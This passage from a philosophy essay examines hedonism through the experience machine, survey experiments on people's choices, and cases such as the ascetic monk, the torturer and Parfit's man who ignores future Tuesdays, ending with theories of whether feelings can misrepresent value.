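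The desire theorist also has to accept that some people want to plug in. If getting what they want is good for people, life in the machine would be better for this minority, which conflicts with the common judgement that such a life isn't good for anybody. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) therefore questions the standard view that the machine refutes hedonism but poses no problem for desire-based theories.

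### Gloor's two machines

Gloor describes two cases in which people choose whether to enter an experience machine. In *Authenticity*, all involuntary suffering has ended and life outside the machine is excellent, but life inside is even better. Inside, you might live in a cosy house in a beautiful forest with your partner and closest friends, and whenever this became slightly dull, a wizard would arrive with an adventure. The friends would be programs that had a point of view only while you were with them.

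According to Gloor, hedonism arguably commits people to loving their friends for the feelings they provide and not for who they are. But he acknowledges that someone could find it more self-absorbed to stay outside the machine because they want to feel special about friendships that happen to exist already. He adds that a year earlier he would have entered the machine without hesitation, because specific relationships were then a much smaller part of his identity.

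*Reunion* is about two other people. The world's problems have been solved, and everyone is about to enter a machine. Eleven years ago, the two promised each other unending love and then had to hide in different parts of the world. They spent a decade searching for each other, and each recently gave up, assuming the other had died. You know they are now in queues a few kilometres apart, minutes from entering their machines. If you say nothing, each will soon have a blissful reunion with a simulation of the other.

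If only feelings matter, you have no reason to tell them, and some reason not to, since the simulated reunions will happen sooner if you don't. But they spent ten years looking for each other, not for the feeling of having found each other. If you stay silent, you let them decide without knowing the fact that matters most to them, though you don't override a decision as Allan did, because neither has refused the machine. They would lose little if you told them, because they could still enter the machines afterwards.

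Choosing for other people also removes some of the usual doubts about Nozick's case. Your own fear of tanks and electrodes should not affect your answer, and the couple's lives are about to change completely whatever you do. Gloor claims only that it is defensible to care about such things. He notes that even readers who would happily enter a machine themselves might hesitate to keep the couple apart.

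### From a refusal to a value

These cases suggest that a view based only on feelings leaves out three things people care about. People have goals that a convincing simulation would not achieve, such as finding a particular person. They also want to know and affect the world they actually live in, and to have authority over their own lives, including authority to turn down pleasure.

Critics of hedonism have to get from the fact that people care about reality to the claim that reality is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that caring about something does not prove it valuable. Most people want wealth, for example, but that alone does not make it wrong to be indifferent to it. The better argument is that the value of reality best explains why so many people care about it. That argument fails if something else better explains why people refuse the machine, such as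 distrust of it or *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are.

Phoebe's case depends less on this. Even if almost everyone else would love to plug in, Allan should still have read the notice on her door.

### What people choose in experiments

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias by reversing the choice. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that their whole life had been a computer program. They could stay connected or return to reality. He told some students nothing about their real life, others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and others that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

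The reversal makes the machine the familiar option, so any bias towards the familiar now favours it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to make neither option familiar. Students read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. They said which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring effects on anyone else.

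Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made both his possible lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports two later surveys in which Americans recruited online chose for themselves. The first survey used a tidied-up version of Nozick's machine. In the second, all the participant's family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

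| Experiment | Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an undescribed reality | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | about 80 | about 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 90% |
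| Weijers | Tidied-up machine, for oneself | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 | 32% |

Nozick was therefore right about his own version of the machine, but the majority who choose reality can easily be reversed by changing the scenario. Weijers estimates that removing irrelevant details raised the share of people choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger added about 12 points, and describing the stranger's past as split between the machine and reality added about 12 more.

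Many of the original refusals also had little to do with the value of reality. About a third of the people who refused in Weijers's study rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. Weijers also discounted people who found the machine "scary or unnatural". This seems unfair to those who meant "unnatural", since one of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine was that it is artificial. Training in philosophy does not seem to help people accept the story as given. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality ignored or embellished some part of it, compared with 39% of other people.

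De Brigard's groups were very small, and his results for Monaco and for the undescribed reality differ by a single student. His figure of 13% comes only from the prison version, though writers sometimes quote it as if it described reversed machines in general. Almost anyone would avoid prison, even without a bias toward the status quo. The Monaco version is more informative. Someone who cares about either pleasure or reality should prefer to be a multimillionaire artist, yet half the students chose to stay in the machine, plausibly because they were attached to the life they knew.

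Another philosopher, Basil Smith, criticised these experiments and ran his own with a more varied group from two countries. When he emphasised that participants would have to start a new life in reality, 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in a similar version by De Brigard. The basic finding therefore holds outside American classrooms, but Smith disputes that it reveals a bias. The students who stayed would have lost every person and place they knew if they had left, and it is reasonable to want to keep what one loves.

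Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. His evidence is that acceptance of the machine rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends had already left. But a hedonist can attribute the rise to reality being much less pleasant without them. Both versions of the machine also promised freedom from illness and disability, which Nozick did not mention. In the first survey, people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to choose the machine, although Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number.

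The two lives in Rowland's experiment are equally pleasant. If only pleasure matters, they are equally good for Boris, and people should have no preference. But 73 of the 81 participants chose reality. Participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, which is a serious flaw. Still, when Rowland asked for their reasons, only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself.

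Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, objects that the experiment makes reality a "freebie". Even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose reality, because they lose nothing by it and there is a 1% chance that reality has some value. This is a good reason not to treat the 90% as a measure of how much people value reality. But it does not explain what Rowland's participants wrote, since few of them seem to have been hedonists allowing for the chance that they were wrong.

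Rowland's use of De Brigard's results is less convincing. Many more students chose reality when it meant Monaco than when it meant prison, and Rowland infers that they value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. But a student who valued pleasure alone would also prefer Monaco to prison. The study's best evidence that anyone valued reality is probably the three students who chose prison.

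Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but does not change what they perceive. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. We would expect this if many people who refuse the machine object to losing contact with the world rather than to artificial pleasure. A pill is also more familiar than the machine, so some of the rise may reflect less fear. Taking the pill would not have cut the 47% who refused it off from reality, so they must have objected to something else, perhaps to feelings that do not suit the situation.

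Other researchers have studied the question without experience machines. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had participants make choices for people who held false beliefs. 42% treated a person's welfare as independent of the person's beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29% cared about both. Most participants therefore thought that facts a person never discovers can affect how well off she is.

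De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks status quo bias may explain people's reluctance to plug in, and now adds risk aversion. He also mentions people who find meaning in Second Life, an online virtual world. Their experience is weak evidence about Nozick's machine, because the other people in Second Life are real and users know they are in a virtual world.

Together, the experiments show that Nozick's original survey question is a poor measure of what people value, because its wording strongly affects the answer. They do not show that people value only pleasure, since about 45% of Weijers's students chose reality for Boris even though his life there would be much less enjoyable.

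### Why a hedonist might refuse too

Hedonists can accept that people are right to refuse an experience machine in practice. People who gave up real friends and knowledge for promised pleasure would usually end up with less pleasure, so a strong attachment to reality is a useful rule of thumb. A rule against interfering in other people's lives is also useful, because people generally know better than their neighbours what will make them happy.

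In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, Rawlette holds that a hedonist should not enter the experience machine or override anyone's autonomy, except in situations so unlike the usual thought experiments that doing so would no longer seem strange. The interview also covers why, according to hedonism, people should often think and act as though it were false.

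A hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure has a further reason to stay outside. She can add more blissful lives by persuading two other people to plug in than by plugging in herself. She should enter only when nobody outside needs her any more. This is a good reason for a utilitarian to refuse, but Nozick asks which life would be better for the person living it, and by that standard she makes a sacrifice by staying out.

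The same approach gives Allan plenty of reasons to leave Phoebe alone. He might be wrong about what she would enjoy, the machine might fail, and people would feel unsafe if their neighbours did such things. Carlsmith's story removes most of these reasons, because Phoebe does get more pleasure and her family never finds out. Hedonists reply that our sense of right and wrong developed in a world where kidnappers cause misery, and that we cannot switch it off just because we are told that this kidnapping went well.

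That is a plausible account of why the story feels so disturbing, and people's trouble with the details of Nozick's machine makes it more plausible. But it also implies that if everything happened as Carlsmith describes, Allan improved the world, and Wendell is upset only because he is applying a generally useful rule to a case it does not fit. Wendell would say that he objects to what Allan did to Phoebe, and would still object if he were certain that nothing had gone wrong. A hedonist can respect Phoebe's refusal only as long as respecting it is likely to produce more pleasure.

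An argument like the rule-of-thumb reply also applies to pleasure. People usually enjoy food, company and success at difficult tasks, so perhaps pleasure seems valuable only because it is normally a sign that something valuable is happening. A hedonist will answer that pleasure is obviously good even when nothing else valuable is happening. But Phoebe finds it just as obvious that her family matters apart from the pleasure it gives her, so the rule-of-thumb reply works only if there is some other reason to trust the hedonist's conviction over hers.

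### Whether Phoebe is mistaken

A hedonist can also say that Phoebe is wrong to prefer her real life. The hedonist then has to describe her mistake, as Gloor demands, without starting from the claim that only pleasure is good.

Status quo bias would be a mistake of the right kind, and we can check for it by asking Phoebe what she would want if she learned that she had been in a machine all along. If she said she would rather stay, her refusal may only reflect attachment to whatever life she has. If she said she would want to leave and meet real people, even at some loss of pleasure, status quo bias would not explain her preference.

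Phoebe might also underestimate the pleasure. Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, criticises people who picture a perfectly pleasant life as "a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip" instead of something sublime and full of laughter. We can also correct this mistake without assuming hedonism. Suppose Phoebe spent a week in the machine, came out with a vivid memory of how wonderful it was, and still refused to go back. She would know how it feels to be in the machine, and she could agree that the week had been good as far as it went.

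Matthew Silverstein argues more generally that pleasure shapes all our desires, so even the desire to stay in touch with reality comes from pleasure. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his argument depends on the claim that people are motivated only by pleasure, and people who turn down the machine look like counterexamples. The origin of a desire also does not settle whether its object is valuable. Phoebe may have taken up physics as a child because she enjoyed her teacher's praise, but it does not follow that she is wrong to care now whether her theory is true.

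In a 2009 paper, Rawlette argued that people cannot see where their quick judgements about the machine come from, so these judgements may not track what has value in itself. This is a reasonable warning about survey answers. It applies equally to a quick judgement that the machine would be better, but much less to Phoebe, who thought about the question for a long time and involved a notary.

In her interview, Rawlette discusses a closer test, which a listener proposed. Long ago, someone kidnapped your spouse and substituted a robot so convincing that you never noticed, while your real spouse lives elsewhere with a robot copy of you. Everyone is as happy as before. The listener finds this terrible and says a genuine personal connection is missing. Rawlette might rather have her real spouse, but she suspects this is only her preference. She reasons that the situation is not bad for anybody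 and asks where its badness could come from.

That reasoning assumes what it is supposed to show. The situation is bad for nobody only if a person's life cannot get worse without her feeling it, and the listener denies this. Rawlette has an independent argument, based on her theory that only pleasure and pain reveal their value directly. If that theory is correct, Phoebe has no comparable evidence that her family or her physics matters in itself. But the theory faces Carlsmith's dilemma about whether attending to pleasure reveals any value at all, and a lack of evidence for an opinion would not show that it was false.

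Rawlette is less certain about love than about robots. When asked for the most likely problem with her view, she says she feels strongly that truly caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings either of them. Her theory leads her to think this may be a mistaken intuition that humans have because they are such social creatures. She also allows that she might be unable to conceive of how love could be valuable in itself, and that much cleverer beings might understand it.

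## Judging a pleasure bad or a future agony unimportant

Phoebe turned down extra pleasure for the sake of other things, but she could still agree that the pleasure would have been good. An ascetic might not agree. Suppose a monk eats a ripe peach on a feast day, enjoys it very much, and judges that his pleasure was bad. He thinks pleasure is bad in itself, so his judgment doesn't depend on whether it distracted him from prayer or will make fasting harder tomorrow. On his view, enjoying a second peach would have made things worse.

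On the phenomenal view, the monk's opinion is false because how the pleasure felt determines its value. The pleasure's being private does not make it worth whatever he says it is worth. As Sinhababu points out, "subjective" in "subjective experience" means internal to the mind, not dependent on anyone's attitude to the experience. His pleasure and the pain of his toothache both exist only in his mind, but his opinion of their value does not determine how either feels.

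The monk claims that pleasure is bad in itself and without qualification, which Rawlette considers incoherent. Yet he is easy to understand, because he gives away the rest of the basket and warns the novices about peaches. Rawlette herself describes an intrinsically bad thing as one that is never worth pursuing as an end and is worth avoiding, other things being equal. If the monk says this about pleasure, he seems to be wrong rather than confused. Rawlette would answer that people understand "worth avoiding" only because they have felt bad, so he cannot sensibly apply the phrase to the opposite feeling. But that answer depends on her theory of how people acquire the concept, and the monk can use the phrase without accepting that theory.

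Attitude theorists disagree about the monk, because he liked the peach and disapproved of liking it. Those who give authority to people's opinions usually appeal to *idealised attitudes*, the attitudes a person would have if he knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully. Suppose the monk condemns pleasure only because he believes the founder of his order did, and would change his mind if he learned that the founder loved peaches. His opinion is then mistaken even on this version of the attitude view. But if he would still hold it however much he learned and reflected, these theorists have no grounds for calling it wrong.

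### The torturer's pleasure

A torturer who enjoys his work may also approve of it, so that his feeling and opinion agree. Almost everyone else thinks his pleasure is worthless or makes things worse. Rawlette holds that all pleasure is intrinsically good, including his. On this view, if his pleasure feels as good as that of someone who enjoys nursing a hurt bird back to health, the two pleasures have equal intrinsic value.

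She still concludes that his pleasure in torture is bad all things considered. A tendency to enjoy other people's suffering is one of the worst possible character traits, she says, because it sets a person's interests against everyone else's. His pleasure is good in itself, but the harm done by this trait "swamps" that goodness.

Suppose a victim's suffering amounts to −90 and the torturer's pleasure to +5. The total is −85, which is slightly better than if a bored torturer had caused the same suffering. Rawlette can explain why this sounds wrong, since a man who enjoys torture will probably do it again. But if he dies that night, before his enjoyment can affect anything else, she has to say that his enjoyment made the outcome slightly better. Brentano would deny that pleasure in something so bad has any value.

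Rawlette can reply that people are still reacting to the torturer's character, which repels them even when they know he is dead. This plausibly explains the reaction, but it commits her to saying that his cruelty was bad only because of the suffering it tended to produce. People who think cruelty is bad in itself will not be satisfied with that.

Some hedonists try to give the torturer's pleasure less weight. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo 2020) describes one such theory, *objective hedonism*. On this theory, a person's well-being consists of enjoyable experiences, but how much each one contributes depends partly on the worth of what she enjoys. The torturer can therefore gain much less from his evening than the bird's rescuer gains from hers. Fanciullo thinks this departs from the basic hedonist principle that enjoyment is the good, and prefers *reliabilist hedonism*. That theory leaves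 the value of each enjoyment unchanged and adds that a person's intuitions about what is good for her track what has reliably led to enjoyment in her own experience.

Reliabilist hedonism helps explain opinions that do not seem to be about pleasure. After thirty years in the monastery, the monk may have found that fasting leaves him calm and feasting leaves him restless. His sense that fasting is good for him would then be a fairly accurate summary of what he has enjoyed, even though his theory that pleasure is bad in itself is false. The torturer's case is more troubling, because if cruelty has reliably pleased him, his sense that cruelty is good for him seems accurate too. A hedonist can accept this, since something can be good for the torturer and terrible for everyone else, but that will not satisfy anyone who thinks his pleasure does not benefit even him.

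### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

The monk has a principle, however strange, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who dismisses future agony without one. He is a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anybody, but he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. If he needs an operation, he will choose a very painful one next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

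Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so chooses a painful operation on a Tuesday over a less painful one on another day. The man has no false beliefs that might explain this choice. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit says his choice is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Other people who choose the worse pain have reasons, such as wanting to do penance, toughen themselves, strengthen their will or become wiser.

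Parfit does not think unusual tastes are irrational. He loves cold showers, which other people hate, and many people cannot bear the squeak of chalk but do not mind very similar squeaks. Nobody needs a reason for such reactions. In his view, people can be criticized when, in choosing among pains and pleasures, they treat equally bad pains differently because of an arbitrary line.

Parfit (1995), in *An Interview with Derek Parfit*, says that indifference to future Tuesdays resembles the common bias towards the near future but is more obviously arbitrary. Many people show this bias when they put off a visit to the dentist knowing that the delay will make it worse. Parfit also compares the indifference to the attitude of a man who cares only half as much about anything more than a year away, and who would therefore choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months.

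On the phenomenal view, the agony will be as bad on Tuesday as on any other day, so the man is wrong if he says that it will not matter. But Parfit describes what the man cares about, not what he believes, and a person can fail to care about something he admits is bad. To criticise the man for his indifference alone, a defender of the phenomenal view must also claim that the badness of a pain gives the man a reason to avoid it. Rawlette makes this claim, and thinks that the badness also gives everyone else a reason to help him.

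The obvious argument against the man is that the date of a pain makes no difference to how it feels. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, calls a similar argument the best objection to caring less about the distant future, but warns that it also counts against self-interest. A pain is no less painful for being someone else's. If only the quality of a pain should matter, people should care as much about a stranger's pain as about their own. Rawlette accepts that conclusion, but someone who thinks it reasonable to put herself first cannot use the argument against the man without qualifying it.

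The argument also seems to imply that a preference nearly everybody shares is mistaken. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he has had his operation. A nurse tells him that he either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. He would much rather have had the ten hours, even though that means nine more hours of pain in total.

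Parfit thought that most people would not call this preference irrational, though he later doubted that anything could justify it. A patient who shares it can be relieved to learn that her surgery is over while admitting that her life contains nine more hours of pain than it might have. The man who ignores Tuesdays can also admit that his choice means more pain for him. But he is deciding what will happen, so his preference causes the extra pain, while hers comes too late to cause any.

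### Parfit's objection to idealised attitudes

If the man has all the facts and has thought about them, an appeal to idealised attitudes will not show that he is wrong. Parfit thinks this refutes *subjectivism about reasons*, on which people's reasons for acting come from what they want or would want if they were informed and thinking clearly. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, discusses Parfit's "Agony Argument", which runs roughly as follows:

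1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. According to subjectivism, a person has this reason only if avoiding the agony would serve a desire that she has now, or would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. A person could deliberate ideally and still have no desire now to avoid it.
4. So subjectivism implies that she might have no reason to avoid future agony, and it is false.

Parfit thinks sensations are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that the bad part of pain is the conscious state of having a sensation one dislikes. He therefore does not hold the phenomenal view, though this argument may seem to support it. He agrees with attitude theorists that dislike makes pain bad, but he objects to letting a different attitude, such as the man's indifference on Monday, decide whether Tuesday's agony matters.

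The theories therefore divide over which attitude they count, as their verdicts on the value of each experience for the person who has it show:

| Case | Phenomenal view | Attitude view that counts liking or dislike at the time | Attitude view that counts only idealised opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monk's pleasure | Good in itself | Good for him | Bad for him if his disapproval would survive reflection |
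| The torturer's pleasure | Good in itself | Good for him | Good for him if his approval would survive reflection |
| Agony on a future Tuesday | Bad in itself | Bad for him | Not bad for him if he would dismiss it on reflection |

Only the theories in the last column let opinion override felt experience. Parfit's argument is about reasons, not what is good for someone, but it also challenges these theories. If the man's considered indifference made the agony harmless to him, it is hard to see what would be wrong with scheduling it.

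The philosopher Michael Smith defends idealised attitudes by saying that the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has failed to deliberate ideally. His desires draw an arbitrary distinction, so they are less coherent and unified than those of someone who cares about every day of the week. Parfit answers that a distinction is arbitrary only if nothing justifies it. To call the man's preference arbitrary, Smith has to say that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less, but its being milder is. These are claims about what is worth caring about, which subjectivists cannot make.

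Sobel offers subjectivists a different principle, that if someone will have a reason later to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, so he has a reason on Monday to choose the Wednesday operation. The principle does not require people to want any particular thing in the first place. Sobel compares it with the requirement that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should prefer tea to milk, which subjectivists have always felt free to impose. If critics insist that the principle is not subjectivist, he suggests keeping the theory and no longer calling it subjectivist.

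This answers the argument for the man as Parfit describes him, but Sobel has to restrict the principle. If someone knows that she will become vicious and want to torture people, it is doubtful that she now has a reason to help her future self get what it wants. Sobel therefore considers only cases in which a person's present values do not oppose her future ones. The man who ignores Tuesdays is such a case, because he has nothing against being comfortable on a Tuesday. The monk is excluded because he knows on the eve of the feast that he will like the peach, and his present values oppose that liking. Sobel's principle can therefore show that indifference to future agony is a mistake, but not whether the monk's disapproval is one.

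### Street's coherent eccentric

Sharon Street, who holds that the badness of pain depends on our attitudes, defends Parfit's man in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She argues that people who call him irrational have not imagined him in enough detail. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports two ways she adds detail to the case.

On one reading of Parfit's Future Tuesday Indifference example, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules agony for the next day, and on Tuesday he wakes up horrified and tries to escape it, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. This reading fits Parfit's description, in which the man minds pain in the normal way on Tuesdays. It also makes Monday's choice look less like a private eccentricity and more like cruelty to someone who cannot object yet.

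In the other, the man, whom Street calls Indy, does not mind pain even when Tuesday comes. Because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he regularly becomes detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals, and these periods happen to fall on Tuesdays. It now seems quite sensible for Indy to schedule his operation for a Tuesday.

The blog post objects that Indy's pain probably does not feel the same on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding his pain and work out what day it was. He is then choosing to have operations when they will not make him suffer, which almost anyone would do. To test whether he is really indifferent, the post imagines offering him a choice:

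- On Tuesday, a machine will give him the full experience of intense suffering, after making him believe that it is Wednesday so that he does not become detached.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him only moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

Indy seems reasonable because his detachment changes his experience, and a defender of the phenomenal view can agree that such an experience is less bad. This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man, but it does not prove that a man who knowingly chose the worse suffering would be making an error. Street could say that he is coherent but utterly alien, and that we recoil because we care about suffering and he does not.

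Her view has similar implications for cruelty. Philosophers often test theories like hers with an ideally coherent Caligula, whose values all fit together and who judges that he has good reason to torture people for fun. If coherence is enough to keep the Tuesday man's indifference from being false, the same is true of Caligula's judgement. Some people will accept both results and reasonably add that they would still stop Caligula. Others will think that a theory of error should be able to explain what is wrong with him beyond the fact that other people disapprove of him.

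### If an opinion is only another feeling

On the phenomenal view, we can say that Caligula, the monk and the man who ignores Tuesdays are all mistaken. But this requires people who can make mistakes, and some hedonists may be tempted to say that a person is just a series of feelings. We can reconstruct their difficulty as a dilemma about the monk's opinion that his pleasure was bad. Either the evaluator who holds this opinion is just the experiencing subject under another name, or he is not.

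Suppose the monk's opinion is only another feeling, such as a pang of displeasure when he thinks about the peach. If the peach gave him 10 units of pleasure and the pang takes away 4, he ends up with 6. The pang changes the total, but it cannot be false, any more than an itch can, so a hedonist who describes the opinion this way cannot say the monk is mistaken about pleasure.

If the opinion is instead a belief about his pleasure, it can be false, and the hedonist can say so. But the monk is then more than a subject of feelings, because he also has thoughts about them that may be correct or incorrect.

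Opinions do seem to be beliefs rather than feelings. In the 1995 interview, Parfit borrows an example from Korsgaard of a woman so depressed that she does not care about anything. Without feeling anything about it now, she can still believe that she has a reason to act, because she will regret it later if she doesn't. The monk can also infer from the premise that all pleasure is bad that the pleasure of the peach was bad, but it makes no sense to infer one pang from another.

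Accepting this requires very little change to the phenomenal view, which is about what makes experiences good or bad and does not imply that people consist only of experiences. Hedonism also allows for beliefs, as long as they have no value in themselves. Rawlette describes a person as a web of experiences, desires and beliefs connected over time, so her theory allows for an evaluator who gets things wrong. The dilemma refutes only a theory on which the evaluator is just the experiencing subject and the evaluator's opinions are false.

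Critics of hedonism may also ask why, once we recognise that the monk thinks about his life, only his feelings should count towards how well it goes. That is a fair question, but the dilemma does not settle it. The ability to be right or wrong does not by itself make being right good for anyone. A map, for example, can be wrong about the course of a river without this being bad for the map. It takes a further argument to show that the monk's life goes better if his opinions are true or if other people respect them.

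### Pleasure in something, and pain seen from outside

One reply to the dilemma is that feelings can be about things, so an opinion might matter through a feeling without being a mere pang. Pallies (2025) develops a theory of this kind in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*. He builds on the philosopher Declan Smithies, who argues that desires matter to well-being because they reduce to pleasure and displeasure. Pallies takes no position on what desires are, but agrees that pleasant and unpleasant attitudes are what matter to well-being.

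According to *hedonic subjectivism*, a person's attitude makes something good for her if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and makes it bad for her if and only if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. A person takes pleasure in something when she has a pleasant experience that represents it. Pallies imagines two violinists at a party who are too absorbed in their playing to notice whether anyone is listening. One is a beginner who would be thrilled to have an audience. The other is a diva who expects attention and would hate to be ignored. Being listened to is good for the beginner, and being ignored is bad for the diva, even though neither ever finds out.

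This theory counts the guests' attention as good in itself for the beginner, in addition to any pleasure it gives her, so it is not hedonism. Pallies is also confident that pleasure is good for people and displeasure bad for them. If the monk is disposed to feel disgust at the thought of having enjoyed the peach, the theory implies that having enjoyed it is bad for him in one way, though the enjoyment itself was still good for him.

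If someone disapproves of a pleasure but feels no displeasure about it, his opinion makes no difference to how good the pleasure is for him. Pallies argues for this with the case of Eva, whose parents told her as a child that it was better to walk to work through the park than through the city. She believes these walks are good for her and values them, but gets no pleasure from them or from thinking about them. Pallies thinks she would be no worse off if she gradually lost this opinion and forgot she had ever held it.

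Most people will probably agree about Eva, but her opinion is unreflective and concerns something trivial. Pallies deliberately avoids examples like knowledge or achievement, which might be good for her whatever she thought of them. That makes the case cleaner, but it also makes her opinion unusually easy to dismiss. The monk has thought about pleasure for thirty years and organised his life around his conclusion. Someone who thinks that considered opinions have authority could reasonably ask Pallies for a case more like the monk's.

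Hedonic subjectivism only partly answers the dilemma. A feeling that represents something can be inaccurate. In Bernard Williams's example, which Pallies borrows, a man looks forward to drinking a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. But the monk's disgust represents something that really happened, since he did enjoy the peach. We could call his disgust mistaken only if it represented his enjoyment *as bad*, and Pallies's definition does not require that.

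Another reply keeps the evaluator and the experiencing subject distinct but explains what the evaluator can learn from the subject. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Rawlette cites as an ally, describes people's ability to step back and see themselves from outside, as one person among many. He calls the self that does this the *objective self*. Nagel argues that the objective self has to consider pain through the sufferer's perspective, where the sufferer's reaction is unmistakable, so it does not need a separate theory to recognize that the pain is bad.

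This convincingly describes what has gone wrong with Parfit's man. On Monday he knows that Tuesday will be agonising, but he does not let Tuesday's perspective inform his judgement. We can say this without assuming that only pleasure and pain matter. Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, similarly wrote of future pain that people have foreseen but not "fore felt". But Sobel doubts that even a perfectly vivid impression of the pain would move every possible person, so a sufficiently strange man might take up Tuesday's perspective and still not care.

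Nagel's description is less useful against the monk, who has just eaten the peach and remembers exactly what it was like. He has taken the perspective of the person enjoying it and still judges the pleasure bad. The sufferer's reaction to agony also includes a desire for it to stop, so an attitude theorist who thinks this desire makes the agony bad can accept everything Nagel says about agony.

### Whether a feeling can be mistaken

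So far the feeling has been the standard for judging the opinion, but in Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates argues that pleasures can be false too. He describes a man who enjoys picturing himself with a great deal of gold, although he will never be rich. His companion Protarchus says that the man's belief is false but that nobody would call the pleasure false. Socrates replies that a false belief is still a real belief, so a false pleasure could still be a real pleasure.

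A defender of the phenomenal view will naturally side with Protarchus and say that the daydream was good while it lasted. But Socrates may also be right that the pleasure misrepresents the man's prospects, since a pleasure can mislead someone about the future and still feel good.

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists now defend a more general version of Socrates's idea. According to *evaluativism*, valence is a representation of value, so an unpleasant experience represents something as bad. *On Valence* (Carruthers 2023) explains that this representation does not involve concepts. It comes in degrees, and is more like an impression of a sound's loudness than like the sentence "This is bad." In pain, the sensory part represents where there is damage or a risk of it, and the valence represents badness.

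The main rival is *imperativism*, on which valence is a kind of command, "more of this!" for pleasure and "less of this!" for displeasure. In the version that Carruthers discusses most, by Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward, the command refers to the experience it belongs to, so an unpleasant experience has the content "less of me!" Someone afraid of a bear has an urge to get away from it, but the unpleasantness of the fear is a command to reduce the fear itself. Other philosophers explain the unpleasantness of pain by desire, as Heathwood does, or by pain's functions. Carruthers says that nobody has yet developed these explanations into a general theory of valence.

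The choice between evaluativism and imperativism affects the dilemma because it bears on whether a feeling can be inaccurate. If a feeling is only a command, as imperativism holds, the monk's disgust may be unwelcome or unwise but not inaccurate, since commands cannot be true or false. Evaluativism holds that valence represents value, so his disgust could be inaccurate without being a belief, and could still change the total.

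Carruthers argues for evaluativism mainly from the role of valence in decisions and learning. When people consider what to do, they imagine the alternatives, feel some pleasure or displeasure at each, and usually choose the one that feels best overall. If the outcome feels better than they expected, the brain raises the value it assigns to outcomes of that kind. The process works because valence reliably carries information about *adaptive value* (roughly, how much something helps or harms a creature's chances of surviving and reproducing). Carruthers concludes that valence represents adaptive value, even if it also has the force of a command.

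Carruthers raises another worry about imperativism, though he does not consider it decisive. Almost all animals that learn from good and bad outcomes, including snails, seem to have valence. But a command about an experience has to refer to a mental state, and many scientists doubt that snails can represent their own mental states. Carruthers allows that the reference might be so simple that it needs no concept of a mind.

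If valence represents adaptive value, it can presumably misrepresent it. Ethylene glycol, a common ingredient of antifreeze, is poisonous but tastes sweet. Someone who tastes it has a pleasant experience that represents the drink as good, even if she correctly believes that it will kill her. Nearly everyone would rely on her opinion rather than her experience. Experience, like opinion, sometimes needs checking, and a belief about the drink's chemistry may provide the check.

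Feelings and opinions are also not fully independent sources of evidence, because beliefs can change valence. Carruthers cites experiments in which people enjoyed a wine more when they expected it to taste good, and found a smell worse when they expected body odour. Jumping out of an aeroplane may be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether the jumper believes her parachute works. The monk's conviction that pleasure is bad could make his next peach less pleasant, and he might then take that as confirmation of his belief.

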